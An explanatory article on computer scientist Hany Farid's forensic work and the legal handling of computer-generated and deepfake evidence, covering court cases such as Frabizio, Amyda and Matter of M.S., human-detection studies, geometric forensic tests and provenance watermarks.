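# Hany Farid on deepfakes as courtroom evidence and the deepfake defense

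## Before deepfakes: defendants who said that images were computer-generated, 2002–2016

Hany Farid is an American computer scientist who examines images, audio and video for signs that someone has altered or fabricated them, a field called digital forensics. He taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 to 2019 and then spent seven years at the University of California, Berkeley. Dartmouth announced in *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026) that he would return in July, and his faculty page there, *Professor Hany Farid*, now lists him. He helped to develop PhotoDNA, which technology companies use to find known images of child abuse, and co-founded GetReal Security, a company that analyzes suspected fakes. He also works as an expert witness, a specialist whom a court allows to give opinions as well as facts. Federal prosecutors had put him forward as one by 2005.

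A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it passes as genuine. Deepfakes create problems for courts because a party can offer one as evidence, or can dismiss a genuine recording by saying that it is, or might be, a deepfake. The second tactic is known as the deepfake defense. Defendants made similar claims before deepfakes existed. In the 2000s, defendants charged with possessing child abuse images said that the pictures were computer-generated and that no real child had been photographed.

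### How US courts screen recordings and experts

Before a jury sees a recording, the party offering it has to authenticate it by showing the court that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar. The party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine, and the judge need not be personally convinced. Testimony from someone who was there and recognizes the scene is often enough. Authentication concerns admissibility, which is whether the judge lets the jury see the item. Jurors then decide its weight, or how much to believe it, and many doubts about a recording are left for them to resolve after they have seen it and heard the objections.

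Experts face a stricter test under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), because the judge has to ask whether the expert's method is reliable. Gertner (2006), in *United States v. Frabizio*, went through the five factors the Court suggested: whether anyone can test the method or has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended the inquiry to experts who rely on experience rather than science, and told judges not to treat the factors as a fixed checklist.

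### The duty to prove a real child

In the abuse-image cases, investigators could authenticate a file by showing that it came from the defendant's computer. They also had to show that the child in it existed, which was harder.

Congress had tried to spare prosecutors from having to prove that an image showed a real child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 banned any sexually explicit image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor, including images made without any child. The Supreme Court struck down that language in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a virtual image records no crime and that making it creates no victim. The government had warned that even experts might struggle to tell virtual images from real ones, but the Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

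Possessing an image of a real child remained a crime, but the government now had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the child was real. The justices did not say how, as Judge Sandra Lynch of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, stressed in *United States v. Rodriguez-Pacheco* (2007). Congress outlawed obscene virtual images in 2003, but a defendant charged with ordinary possession could still claim that the picture was computer-generated.

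### A program to tell photographs from graphics

Farid thought software might settle the question. In *How Realistic is Photorealistic?*, Lyu and Farid (2005) cited *Ashcroft* as a reason for their work and started from the idea that a rendered picture can fool the eye and still differ statistically from a photograph. At that time, an artist made a rendered picture by building a three-dimensional model, giving it color and texture, and letting software compute how it would look under virtual lights.

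Their program takes the central 256 by 256 pixels of an image and splits each of the three color channels into subbands, each of which holds the detail of one size and one orientation. Photographs are mostly smooth, so most values in a subband lie near zero, with a few large ones at the edges of things. Four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) describe the shape of that distribution. Edges also continue from one place, size and color channel to the next, which makes each value partly predictable from its neighbors. The program therefore fits a prediction and measures how far it misses:

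p = log(v) − log(|Qw|), where w = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀv

Here v holds the magnitudes in one subband, Q holds the magnitudes of their neighbors, and w holds the nine weights that best predict v. The rest of the description is the same four statistics, computed on the errors p. With three sizes, three orientations and three colors, that makes 216 numbers per image.

Lyu and Farid then trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary between two groups, on 32,000 photographs and 4,800 rendered images, and tested it on another 8,000 and 1,200. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the collection, it classified 66.8 percent of the photographs correctly and misclassified 1.2 percent of the rendered images as photographs. (The journal version's introduction reverses these figures; they are given here as in the results table of the preprint, Lyu and Farid, *How Realistic is Photorealistic?*)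 The false positive rate (photographs classified as fake) was therefore about 33 percent, and the false negative rate (fakes classified as photographs) was about 1 percent.

If the program misclassifies a rendering as a photograph, a jury may convict someone over a picture that was lawful to own. If it misclassifies a photograph as a rendering, the prosecution loses an image of a real child as evidence, and the defense gains a helpful result from the government's own expert. At the published rates, a result of "photograph" was strong evidence, about 56 times as likely for a real photograph as for a rendering. A result of "computer-generated" was weak evidence because it was only three times as likely for a rendering as for a photograph.

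Those ratios hold only if the images in a case resemble the test collection, and they might not. The collection was a broad mix of lightly compressed indoor and outdoor scenes from a few websites. When Lyu and Farid tried seven rendered images from another site, the program misclassified two as photographs, a rate far above 1 percent, though seven is a tiny sample.

### *United States v. Frabizio*

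Farid's program for distinguishing photographs from computer-generated images came up in the Massachusetts case of Rudy Frabizio, whom the government had charged with possessing abuse images. Nineteen of the images were in dispute, and the government first offered Farid as a witness to show that they were real. According to a footnote in Judge Nancy Gertner's opinion of August 2006, defense counsel pointed out that the program classified photographs as computer-generated 30 percent of the time and had labeled a surrealistic cartoon dragon called "Zembad" as real. The government withdrew Farid after one day of the hearing, for reasons Gertner did not record.

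The two lines of attack were not equally strong. The 30 percent figure is close to the published rate at which the program mistook photographs for computer-generated images, an error that favors defendants. Even if all nineteen images had been genuine photographs, the program would be expected to call about six of them computer-generated. That is awkward for a prosecutor, but it gives no reason to distrust the program when it classifies an image as a photograph. The dragon does give such a reason, because the program classified a rendering as a photograph. However, a single error is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, and their published rate was low.

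The government replaced Farid with Thomas Musheno, an FBI photographic examiner who worked by eye. Musheno had concluded that six of the images showed real children and that ten more appeared to. The government said that the other three showed identified victims. He went through a checklist of seventeen kinds of visual inconsistency, such as shadows, perspective and focus, and then considered fourteen human characteristics, such as skin texture. When asked whether he had ever been tested on a blind sample of real and virtual images, he replied, "I've never been tested." His field had no known error rate. A colleague who already knew his conclusions reviewed each of his reports, and no reviewer had ever disagreed with him. There was no set number of features that an image had to show before he could call it real.

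Musheno had shortcomings as a witness, but Gertner excluded all of his testimony mainly because, on the evidence before her, nobody could tell by looking whether these particular images were real or virtual. An expert in visual inspection therefore could not help the jury. Letting Musheno testify, she wrote, would be "like allowing a dentist to identify the causes of glaucoma." She cited Lyu and Farid's paper, among other literature, for the view that the eye can fail. Farid's research thus contributed to the exclusion of Musheno, who had replaced him after the government dropped him as a witness.

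Daubert favors methods with a known error rate, but a known rate can also give opposing counsel something to attack, so experts have some incentive not to establish one. Defense counsel drew her best material against Farid from the known rate. Musheno had no rate to attack, and the judge held its absence against him only after three days of hearings.

The government asked Gertner to reconsider. In her second *United States v. Frabizio* opinion (November 2006), she largely refused, but she let the government add evidence on the state of the technology. She also corrected the impression that prosecutors had to prove to a certainty that the images were not virtual. They had to prove it "by the usual standards — no more, no less." She wrote that whether a viewer could tell real images from virtual ones was a question of fact whose answer might change over time.

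### Can people tell?

Farid's group tested whether people could tell computer-generated portraits from photographs. Olivia Holmes, a Dartmouth undergraduate whose thesis he supervised, said she studied people instead of programs because statistical methods were highly sensitive to compression and resolution, which vary in any real case. For *How Realistic is Photorealistic?* (2015), which takes its title from the earlier paper, Holmes collected thirty rendered portraits from 2013 and 2014 and matched each with a photograph of someone of similar age, sex, race and pose. She evened out brightness and contrast so that neither would show which images were rendered. Then 250 people, recruited online, judged all sixty faces, each at a random size from 100 to 600 pixels.

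Viewers recognized photographs about 91 percent of the time at every size. They correctly identified rendered faces only 52 percent of the time at the smallest size, which is close to guessing, and never more than 65 percent of the time. In an earlier study from Farid's laboratory, which used faces rendered between 2007 and 2010, viewers had correctly identified more than 80 percent of rendered images at best. Holmes attributed the drop to better graphics.

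Training mostly made people more willing to answer "computer-generated" and only slightly improved their ability to tell rendered faces from photographs. Holmes showed a new group of 250 people twenty labeled examples before the same task. Their accuracy on rendered faces rose, to 80 percent at best, while their accuracy on photographs fell to between 79 and 87 percent. Averaged over the six sizes, d′ rose from 1.64 without training to 1.73 with it. This measures how well people can tell two things apart, regardless of any preference for one answer, and zero means guessing. People did worse when shown only a single feature, such as the eyes or mouth.

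| Who or what judged | Photographs called computer-generated | Computer-generated images called photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Program (Lyu and Farid) | 33% | 1% |
| Untrained viewers (Holmes) | 8–9% | 35–48% |
| Viewers after training (Holmes) | 13–21% | 20–33% |

The program and the viewers judged different pictures, made about a decade apart, so the rows don't show which was more accurate. The program tended to mistake photographs for renderings, while untrained people tend to mistake renderings for photographs, an error that hurts a defendant whose picture really is a rendering.

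Holmes called her viewers unreliable. Mader, Banks and Farid (2017) described people as "fairly good" at the task, based on the group's earlier results, in *Identifying Computer-Generated Portraits*, a follow-up on training and incentives. The two descriptions are not far apart, since people do much better than chance but a good deal worse than one would want if a conviction depended on a single glance.

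### The bare possibility of a virtual image

The appeals courts had settled the legal question years before Holmes ran her experiments, and most had never shared Gertner's doubts. In *Rodriguez-Pacheco*, decided six months after Gertner's first ruling, the defendant had pleaded guilty to possessing at least one image of a real child but denied possessing ten, the number that would lengthen his recommended sentence. An FBI analyst testified about how to recognize a real person in a picture and applied his criteria to most of the images. Prosecutors never asked his opinion of the tenth. The trial judge applied the analyst's criteria to it himself and found that the child was real.

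Lynch, writing for the majority, upheld the sentence. She held that no rule required the government to call an expert, and every circuit to address the question had agreed. She relied on the First Circuit's own decision in *United States v. Nolan* (1987), which held that the mere possibility of fakery, without supporting evidence, does not defeat a finding based on common sense. Prosecutors need not rule out every conceivable way of making a picture without a real child. They keep the burden of proof, but a defendant who wants the court to take the possibility seriously may call his own expert, which this defendant had not done.

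Judge Juan Torruella dissented. He thought the trial judge was not qualified to decide the point alone, given the state of digital imaging. The analyst's testimony lends him some support. The analyst had said that when the FBI had only a single image of a person, it would not positively conclude that the person was real, because a skilled artist with enough time could produce one perfect fake. No one established whether the tenth image belonged to a series, so the trial judge may have reached a conclusion that the analyst would have declined to draw.

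Lynch also relied on facts specific to her time. She saw no sign that producers of abuse images had widely switched to virtual ones, and some of the pictures in the case had appeared in magazines of the 1970s and 1980s, before realistic rendering existed. The other circuits' belief that jurors can tell real images from virtual ones was also reasonable given the graphics of 2007. Holmes's figures make that belief harder to defend, since viewers missed more than a third of the rendered faces. *Rodriguez-Pacheco* allows for technology to change the outcome, but in practice a defendant who wants to show that the technology has changed must find and pay for an expert.

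## Real recordings called fake: the deepfake defense from 2017 to 2026

Defendants in the abuse-image cases could say that the child in a picture did not exist. After software for making deepfakes began to circulate online in 2017, litigants could similarly say that the voice in almost any recording was computer-generated, or that the event in almost any video never happened.

In a 2018 paper, *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a danger they called the liar's dividend. Once people know that software can fake a recording, someone caught on a genuine one can try to escape blame by calling it fake. Warning the public about deepfakes therefore also makes false denials easier to believe.

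Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School, applied the idea to trials in *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023). She is especially worried about lawyers who know the evidence is real but use the deepfake defense to make jurors doubt it. Calling an objection a deepfake defense assumes that the recording is genuine, which is often what is in dispute. Someone framed with a deepfake would raise the same objection, so a judge cannot simply refuse to hear it.

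In Delfino's main example of the harm, the person who called a recording fake was an accuser. In March 2021, Pennsylvania police arrested Raffaela Spone, whom prosecutors accused of making deepfakes to harass her daughter's cheerleading rivals. One of the girls had told police that a video of her vaping was fake. Forensic experts who examined it thought it appeared authentic, but its quality was too poor for a firm conclusion. Spone had already received death threats when prosecutors stopped relying on the video in May, after it emerged that the lead officer had judged it fake by eye.

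Farid said in NPR's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* (2023) that in the age of deepfakes "anybody can deny reality." He was referring to recordings of police violence, human rights violations and politicians' misconduct. In July 2025, Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* raised the possibility that lawyers would claim that genuine body-camera footage that police rely on is fake. Farid said the argument "could gain some traction" where people distrust the police.

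In August 2026, Farid told the law firm Nixon Peabody, "Every single day, I see this response: 'It's not me.'" His example was a president denying a real video, so the remark is about public life as much as litigation and doesn't show how often anyone tries the argument in court.

### Judges who asked for evidence about the particular video

Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, whom federal prosecutors charged over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, suggested that AI might have created or altered video of the men there. According to NPR, lawyers for one of them cited a fake video of Barack Obama that researchers had made in 2017, and said the court should therefore doubt riot footage taken from YouTube. The Obama video proved that the technology existed, but it gave no reason to think that anyone had used it on the footage in the case. Both men were found guilty, Reffitt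 by a jury.

Tesla's lawyers argued more broadly in *Huang v. Tesla* (2023) that Elon Musk, like many public figures, is the subject of many deepfakes. They were responding to the family of a man who died when his Tesla crashed in self-driving mode. The family had sued the company and cited Musk's statement at a 2016 conference that two Tesla models could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person." Musk had said it on stage, to two journalists and an audience, and the video had been on YouTube for nearly seven years.

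Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling." She wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then hide behind the possibility of a deepfake. She ordered Musk to testify under oath. This was an easy way to test the claim, since Musk would have to say whether he had made the statement and would risk a perjury charge if he lied. A judge cannot order a criminal defendant to testify, because defendants have a right to stay silent.

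The Iowa Supreme Court considered the deepfake defense in a criminal case, *State v. Amyda*, which Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never recovered the device that made the recording and could not establish its digital history.

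Before trial, Amyda argued that the prosecution could not authenticate the video without a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. He also objected that the video was a copy. Iowa generally lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic, and Amyda said that modern AI raised such a question. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda.

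The justices unanimously affirmed the conviction on October 9, 2026, the law firm Nyemaster Goode reported. They held that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a recording and that the woman's detailed identification was enough. They also held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question about the copy. Amyda's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The First Circuit had reasoned similarly about computer-generated images in *Rodriguez-Pacheco*.

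This rule lets courts reject baseless claims easily. It is harder on a defendant who really has been framed, because he needs evidence of the forgery, and without the device or the original file, an expert may have little to examine. In *Amyda*, the gap in the video's history did not hurt the prosecution's case.

### *Matter of M.S.*: when matching details are not enough

New York's highest court had reached a different result eight months earlier. Wilson (2026), writing for a 4–3 majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, held that a family court should not have admitted three videos that appeared to show a man sexually abusing his girlfriend's 14-year-old daughter. Erie County had accused the mother of failing to protect the girl, and the videos were its only evidence of the abuse.

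The FBI had found the videos on the computer of a man in Syracuse, who said he had hacked into the family's security camera. He did not testify, and neither did the mother, the boyfriend or the daughter. The daughter had denied the abuse in an interview, and the mother had identified her and the boyfriend in screenshots. A police investigator said the living room matched the one in the videos and that he had found objects like those shown in them. An FBI agent said he had noticed no signs of tampering.

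Wilson compared this with *People v. Patterson* (1999), in which the same court had found a store's surveillance video inadequately authenticated even though an officer confirmed that it matched the store's layout. New York courts accept testimony from a witness to the events or from someone who ran, installed or maintained the camera. They also accept expert or lay testimony that a video accurately shows what was in front of the camera. The majority thought the county had offered no adequate authentication of any kind. The hacker had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered, he faced prosecution when he spoke to the FBI, and about two and a half years had passed before agents found the files. The county's lawyers never asked the FBI agent whether he had checked the videos for tampering or was trained to do so.

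The matching room did not make up for this. Most fabricated videos, Wilson wrote, use real details from footage of real people and places and alter only what the forger wants to change. A forger who starts from real footage doesn't have to recreate the couch and the lamp. But Judge Madeline Singas, dissenting, listed matches that would have been much harder to produce. Police found objects used in the abuse scenes in the boyfriend's locked bedroom, where there was no camera. In one video the girl rubbed her arm and the boyfriend asked whether that was where she "got her shot," and the date stamp was from shortly after she had received two vaccinations.

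Singas also cited technical surveys to argue that nobody could have fabricated such scenes convincingly by 2022, when police obtained the videos. Wilson answered that realistic manipulation was widely available by then, but he treated the question as irrelevant because the county had the burden of showing that the videos were reliable. Treating it as irrelevant is the weakest part of his opinion, because if the technology of the time could not produce such a forgery, the growth of deepfakes since then is no reason to doubt the videos. The hacker could still have edited them in simpler ways, however.

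Judge Shirley Troutman, also dissenting, noted that nobody had said the word "deepfake" in the family court. The boyfriend's lawyer had objected to the gap in custody and the possibility of alteration, and the mother's lawyer had said that the video might be "heavily altered." Troutman feared that a party could now suggest a deepfake without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it. She asked whether there were enough experts to do that. Farid gave further reason for concern in July 2026, when he said in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes were getting past tools he had created to spot them.

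Wilson denied going so far. He wrote that circumstantial evidence can still be relevant, that better testimony might have authenticated these videos, and that the court was not finding them fake. Lawyers have read the decision more broadly. Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, describes what appears to be a new rule in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*. Daley (2026) reports in *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* that defense attorneys called the ruling a "clarion call" for verification.

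The Iowa and New York courts differ mainly over who loses when neither side has good evidence. Iowa requires the party attacking a video to have some reason to suspect that particular video, while New York treats a suspicious history as reason enough and requires the party offering the video to dispel the doubt. A New York court might well have excluded the *Amyda* video, since police knew even less about where it came from and the woman in it was asleep.

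### Pfefferkorn's case for the existing rules

In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020), Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued that courts already have the rules they need and that a higher bar for video evidence would do more harm than good. Pfefferkorn pointed out that courts have dealt with forged documents and doctored photographs for as long as either has existed.

She also describes a failed attempt at a stricter rule. In *People v. Beckley* (2010), a California appeals court held that a photograph from MySpace needed support from someone who had been there or an expert who could say it was not faked, because Photoshop had made forgery easy. Another California appeals court rejected that approach in 2015 because the state's supreme court treated eyewitness testimony as only one way to authenticate a photograph. A Colorado appeals court said in 2019 that judges should usually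 look harder at a recording when someone plausibly claims it was falsified, but saw no reason to impose strict requirements in all other cases.

Pfefferkorn expected false accusations against real evidence to be more common than fake evidence. She told NPR that the attempts so far looked like "Hail Mary passes," and that lawyers' duty not to make frivolous arguments should discourage more of them. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarizes a talk in which she still held this view and said that parties had begun to use the deepfake defense but courts had not accepted it. In a survey that the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules commissioned in January 2026, 98 percent of the more than 900 judges who responded had not seen a deepfake challenge. Of the fifteen who had, five thought the committee should consider changing the rules.

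The survey is hard to reconcile with Farid's "every single day" if he meant courtrooms. But people bring him disputed files from newsrooms and police forces as well as lawsuits, while judges see only the objections lawyers raise. The survey also covered only federal judges, and *Huang*, *Amyda* and *M.S.* were all state cases. In *M.S.*, the majority excluded the videos under a 1999 precedent, which supports Pfefferkorn's claim that the old rules are flexible, but it used that flexibility to demand more proof than she thinks wise.

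Pfefferkorn is much closer to Farid on juries. A party that fails to keep a video out of evidence can still tell jurors not to believe it. She warned of a "reverse CSI effect," after the television drama that supposedly taught jurors to expect forensic evidence in every case. Jurors who know that detection tools exist may distrust any video that nobody has run through one. This helps criminal defense lawyers most, since they need only raise a reasonable doubt, and does the most harm to parties who cannot afford experts.

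### Would jurors believe it?

Juries convicted Reffitt and Amyda, but jurors do not explain their verdicts, and other evidence may have persuaded them. If a jury acquitted someone because it mistook a real video for a deepfake, there would probably be no published opinion, because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. Delfino adds that prosecutors may drop a case when it costs too much to prove a video genuine, which would leave no ruling either. The reported cases therefore probably make the defense look less successful than it is.

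Delfino would have the judge decide whether a recording is authentic, instruct the jury accordingly and limit what lawyers can say about deepfakes. That would keep false claims away from jurors, but a defendant who had been framed with a fake recording and failed to convince the judge could not try again with the jury.

Experiments give some idea of how readily people call genuine material fake. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six AI image generators each made a counterpart to every photograph, producing 1,200 fakes. 136 adults with no special training each viewed ten real and ten fake images and classified each as real or synthetic, or said they were unsure.

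Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8 percent of the time. They called 35.8 percent of the real photographs fake and 34.6 percent of the fakes real. The share of real photographs called fake ranged from 27.5 percent for product defects to 51.3 percent for receipts. Participants were less than twice as likely to call a fake photograph fake as to call a real one fake, so their judgment that a photograph is fake is poor evidence of forgery.

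A decade earlier, Olivia Holmes's untrained viewers had called fewer than one photograph in ten computer-generated. They were looking at faces rather than objects, so the gap does not prove that people have grown more suspicious. But Holmes's training made people readier to call real photographs fake, which is something like the liar's dividend on a small scale. Tan and colleagues told their participants that some of the images might be AI-generated, much as a lawyer raising the deepfake defense would tell a jury.

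AI models are little help in rebutting a false claim that a real image is fake. The four general-purpose models that Tan and colleagues tested never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from the hardest generator. If an image could have come from that generator, an answer of "real" is almost no evidence that it is authentic, because the models give that answer for nearly every image, real or fake.

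These were still images, whereas the court fights described above were over video. A larger study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). Overall they did slightly worse than chance. They were too quick to accept fake images and audio and to dismiss genuine video and text. Legal training made no difference, and people felt most confident about the kind of material they judged worst. A recent study by Farid, Sarah Barrington and Emily Cooper also found that listeners could not tell that cloned voices were AI-generated.

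The result for video is the best experimental support for Farid's worry, but the study's 28 items covered four kinds of material, so few were videos, and different clips might have given a different result. Participants were also sorting items rather than deciding a case. Jurors hear from witnesses, as the *Amyda* jury heard from a woman who recognized her own bedroom, and they discuss the evidence before they vote. A more direct test would show mock jurors a genuine video as part of a case, have a lawyer tell half of them it is a deepfake, and compare the verdicts.

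## Examining a disputed file: Farid's tests, testimony and case for provenance records, 2024–2026

People are poor judges of whether a recording is real, so a court needs someone who can measure the file to get a reliable answer. Farid told an American Bar Association webinar in early 2024 that a good analyst has "dozens and dozens of techniques," according to Government Technology's *Keeping Deepfakes Out of Court May Take Shared Effort*. Analysts need that many because each technique works on only some files. Tests of shadows or ears, for example, work only when those features are visible.

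### Vanishing points, shadows and light

A camera produces images that follow the laws of perspective, whereas an AI image generator doesn't compute those laws. A camera with focal length f records a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance from the lens, at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. If a line runs away from the camera in the direction (a, b, c), its image approaches the point (fa/c, fb/c), wherever the line began. Parallel lines in the scene share a direction, so their images converge on the same vanishing point. The edges of floor tiles and of a kitchen counter aligned with them should therefore converge on one point.

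To check, the analyst marks several edges that ought to be parallel and computes the point v that comes closest to all of them, by minimizing

E(v) = Σ (nᵢ · (v − pᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is a point on the i-th line and nᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to that line, so each term is the squared distance from v to one line. Imprecise marking or slight lens distortion can cause small misses, but large ones suggest that no camera took the picture.

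Shadows allow a similar test. Light travels in a straight line from its source, past a point on an object, to that point's shadow, and straight lines in a scene stay straight in a photograph. Lines drawn on the photograph through several points and their shadows should therefore meet at the light source, which may lie outside the frame. The test works with a desk lamp or the sun, and with shadows on any surface, but it assumes that one light dominates the scene.

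In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) tried both tests on images from DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. In all 25 kitchens he generated, the floor tiles were consistent with one another but not with the counter. In all 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny sidewalk, the shadows were inconsistent with one light source, although many looked plausible. He did not run the tests on a matching set of real photographs, so the study does not show how often an analyst would wrongly fail a genuine one.

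The lighting test was less decisive. The brightness of a matte sphere varies with the direction its surface faces, so an analyst can use the shading to estimate nine numbers that describe the light falling on it. Spheres in the same scene should give nearly the same numbers. In *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) compared pairs of spheres within ten DALL·E 2 images. Their agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.54 to 0.69. He had no pairs from real photographs for comparison, and few disputed recordings contain a sphere. For other objects, the analyst must first estimate the surface's shape, which is not always possible.

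Farid warned in 2022 that it might be only a matter of time before generators learned perspective, but he was still teaching the geometric tests in 2025. In his TED talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), he asked the audience to imagine an officer who receives a photograph of four captured soldiers and has ten minutes to act. According to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* (2025), an AI-generated image of kneeling captives had no coherent vanishing point. Farid's team also examines noise, the fine grain in a picture. Generators make an image by removing noise step by step, and what remains can differ from the noise a camera leaves.

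Better image generators weaken the geometric tests mainly as evidence that a picture is real. Photographs will still follow the rules of perspective, so a large inconsistency will remain hard to explain in an unaltered picture. But a fake with correct geometry will also pass the tests, and a party facing a deepfake defense needs to show that the picture is real.

### Faces, speech and compression

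In a face swap, software puts one person's face on another person's head. Farid demonstrated this to a producer of WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* (2025) by switching his face to that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during a Zoom call. The software replaces only the area from eyebrow to chin and cheek to cheek, so the ears still belong to the person underneath. An analyst can compare the folds of the inner ear, and whether the earlobe is attached, with known photographs. This comparison is less useful when a generator has made the whole video, because there is no impostor underneath.

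Mouth movements can reveal a fake because a speaker has to close the lips to say "m," "b" or "p," and a forger who changes the words may fail to make the mouth match. Analysts have also studied how Joe Biden moves his head and stresses words, since an impostor may copy his face and voice without copying these habits. This analysis requires a lot of genuine footage, which exists for a president but rarely for an ordinary litigant.

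JPEG compression shrinks a photograph's file by discarding detail, and Farid says AI systems do this differently from cameras. An analyst can therefore also check whether the compression fits the camera that supposedly took the picture. But messaging apps often compress files again, which can obscure the original pattern. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid said that his company, GetReal Security, looks for traces that it expects to survive recompression and resizing.

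Analysts also use detectors, programs trained on real and fake examples, much as Lyu and Farid trained theirs in 2005. A detector can pick up patterns nobody thought to look for, but it may do badly on fakes from a generator not represented in its training data. A jury also can't learn from its result alone what was wrong with the file.

### Explaining the result to a jury

Farid says he never tells a court that something is fake "because the computer told me so." He names the artifact his team looked for and shows that it is there. An opposing expert can look for the same artifact, and jurors can see for themselves that the lines in a picture do not meet. By contrast, the program at issue in *Frabizio* gave only a label.

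A clear explanation can still be wrong. Thomas Musheno, the FBI examiner in that case, could also name what he had looked for, but nobody knew how often he was mistaken. A judge applying *Daubert* can likewise ask how often any artifact Farid names turns up in genuine recordings.

Farid considers false positives the hardest error to control. If software that monitors video calls keeps flagging real people, he says, users will ignore it as they ignore car alarms. In court, false positives could support false claims that genuine recordings are fake. If 20 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, a detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent of the genuine recordings would flag 19 fakes and 49 genuine recordings. So 72 percent of the recordings it flags would be genuine.

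A more cautious detector usually misses more fakes, and the AI models that Tan and colleagues tested were an extreme case. A missed fake in a criminal trial could lead to someone's conviction.

Axios noted that even a correct expert may not persuade a jury. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, said at the 2024 webinar that, according to studies, video can shape jurors' memories even when they know it might be fake. Paul Grimm, a retired judge, urged courts to hold hearings well before trial so that the parties have time to hire experts and settle disputes over possible fakes.

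### The Pikesville High School recording

In January 2024, a recording spread online that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, disparaging Black students and Jewish people. The school system removed him from the school, and he received threats. Eiswert told police the same day that he believed the recording was AI-generated. He suspected the athletic director, Dazhon Darien. The two had discussed not renewing Darien's contract.

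Police sought expert help. *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) reports that Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated audio and concluded that someone had then edited the clip and added background noise to make it more realistic. A Berkeley professor who gave a second opinion said that "multiple recordings were spliced together," according to charging documents quoted in *An athletic director used AI* (Finley, 2024).

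Finley does not name the Berkeley professor, but it was almost certainly Farid. He taught there at the time and said he had helped police analyze the recording, as Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* reported. It is less clear whether the FBI did its own analysis. Police said an FBI analysis had found the recording inauthentic and that Berkeley's analysis supported it, according to The Washington Times (2024). KVIA reported that one of the two forensic experts was an FBI contractor, so the "FBI analysis" may have been Grigoras's. However, Michigan Public lists experts at the FBI separately from Farid and the other analyst.

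The two experts' findings are compatible but different. Splicing shows that someone assembled the clip, but not that they used AI, because a forger can splice genuine recordings of a person's voice. Only Grigoras's finding, as the charging documents describe it, pointed to AI, and neither finding identified the forger.

Police identified Darien through account records. Someone had emailed the clip to two teachers about half an hour before it appeared on social media. A detective subpoenaed Google and traced the internet address used to create the email account to one of Darien's relatives, and the account's recovery phone number to Darien himself. Police also cited his use of OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat on the school network, which was weak evidence because people use chatbots for many things besides cloning voices.

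Stronger evidence came from Darien's phone, which police needed nine months to unlock. Detectives found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning," bought a subscription to a website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. In April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations, acknowledging that prosecutors could prove the charge but not admitting guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

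The phone evidence supports both experts' conclusion that the recording was not authentic. Examiners do not always have such evidence to check their work against. But Darien took a plea, so the experts never testified before a jury or faced cross-examination at trial. The case is therefore better evidence that forensic analysis can help an investigation than that it can withstand a challenge in court.

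### Watermarks, fingerprints and signed files

Farid also wants companies to create provenance records before any dispute arises. These records show where a file came from and can be attached to the file or kept separately.

A watermark is one kind of provenance record. Google's Gemini puts an invisible mark called SynthID into the images and videos it generates, and Adobe and Meta have systems of their own. Farid told Nixon Peabody that watermarks are effective but only a partial solution. Attackers can interfere with them, people who want to deceive can choose other tools, and nobody can force the makers of open-source generators to add them.

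OpenAI said that downloads from its Sora 2 video app carried a visible watermark and a credential in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Farid told WBUR that paying customers who used OpenAI's programming interface got videos without the visible mark. He also said a forger could very easily remove the credential, which is metadata stored in the file and not visible in the picture. A watermark is therefore good evidence that AI made a recording, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the recording is genuine.

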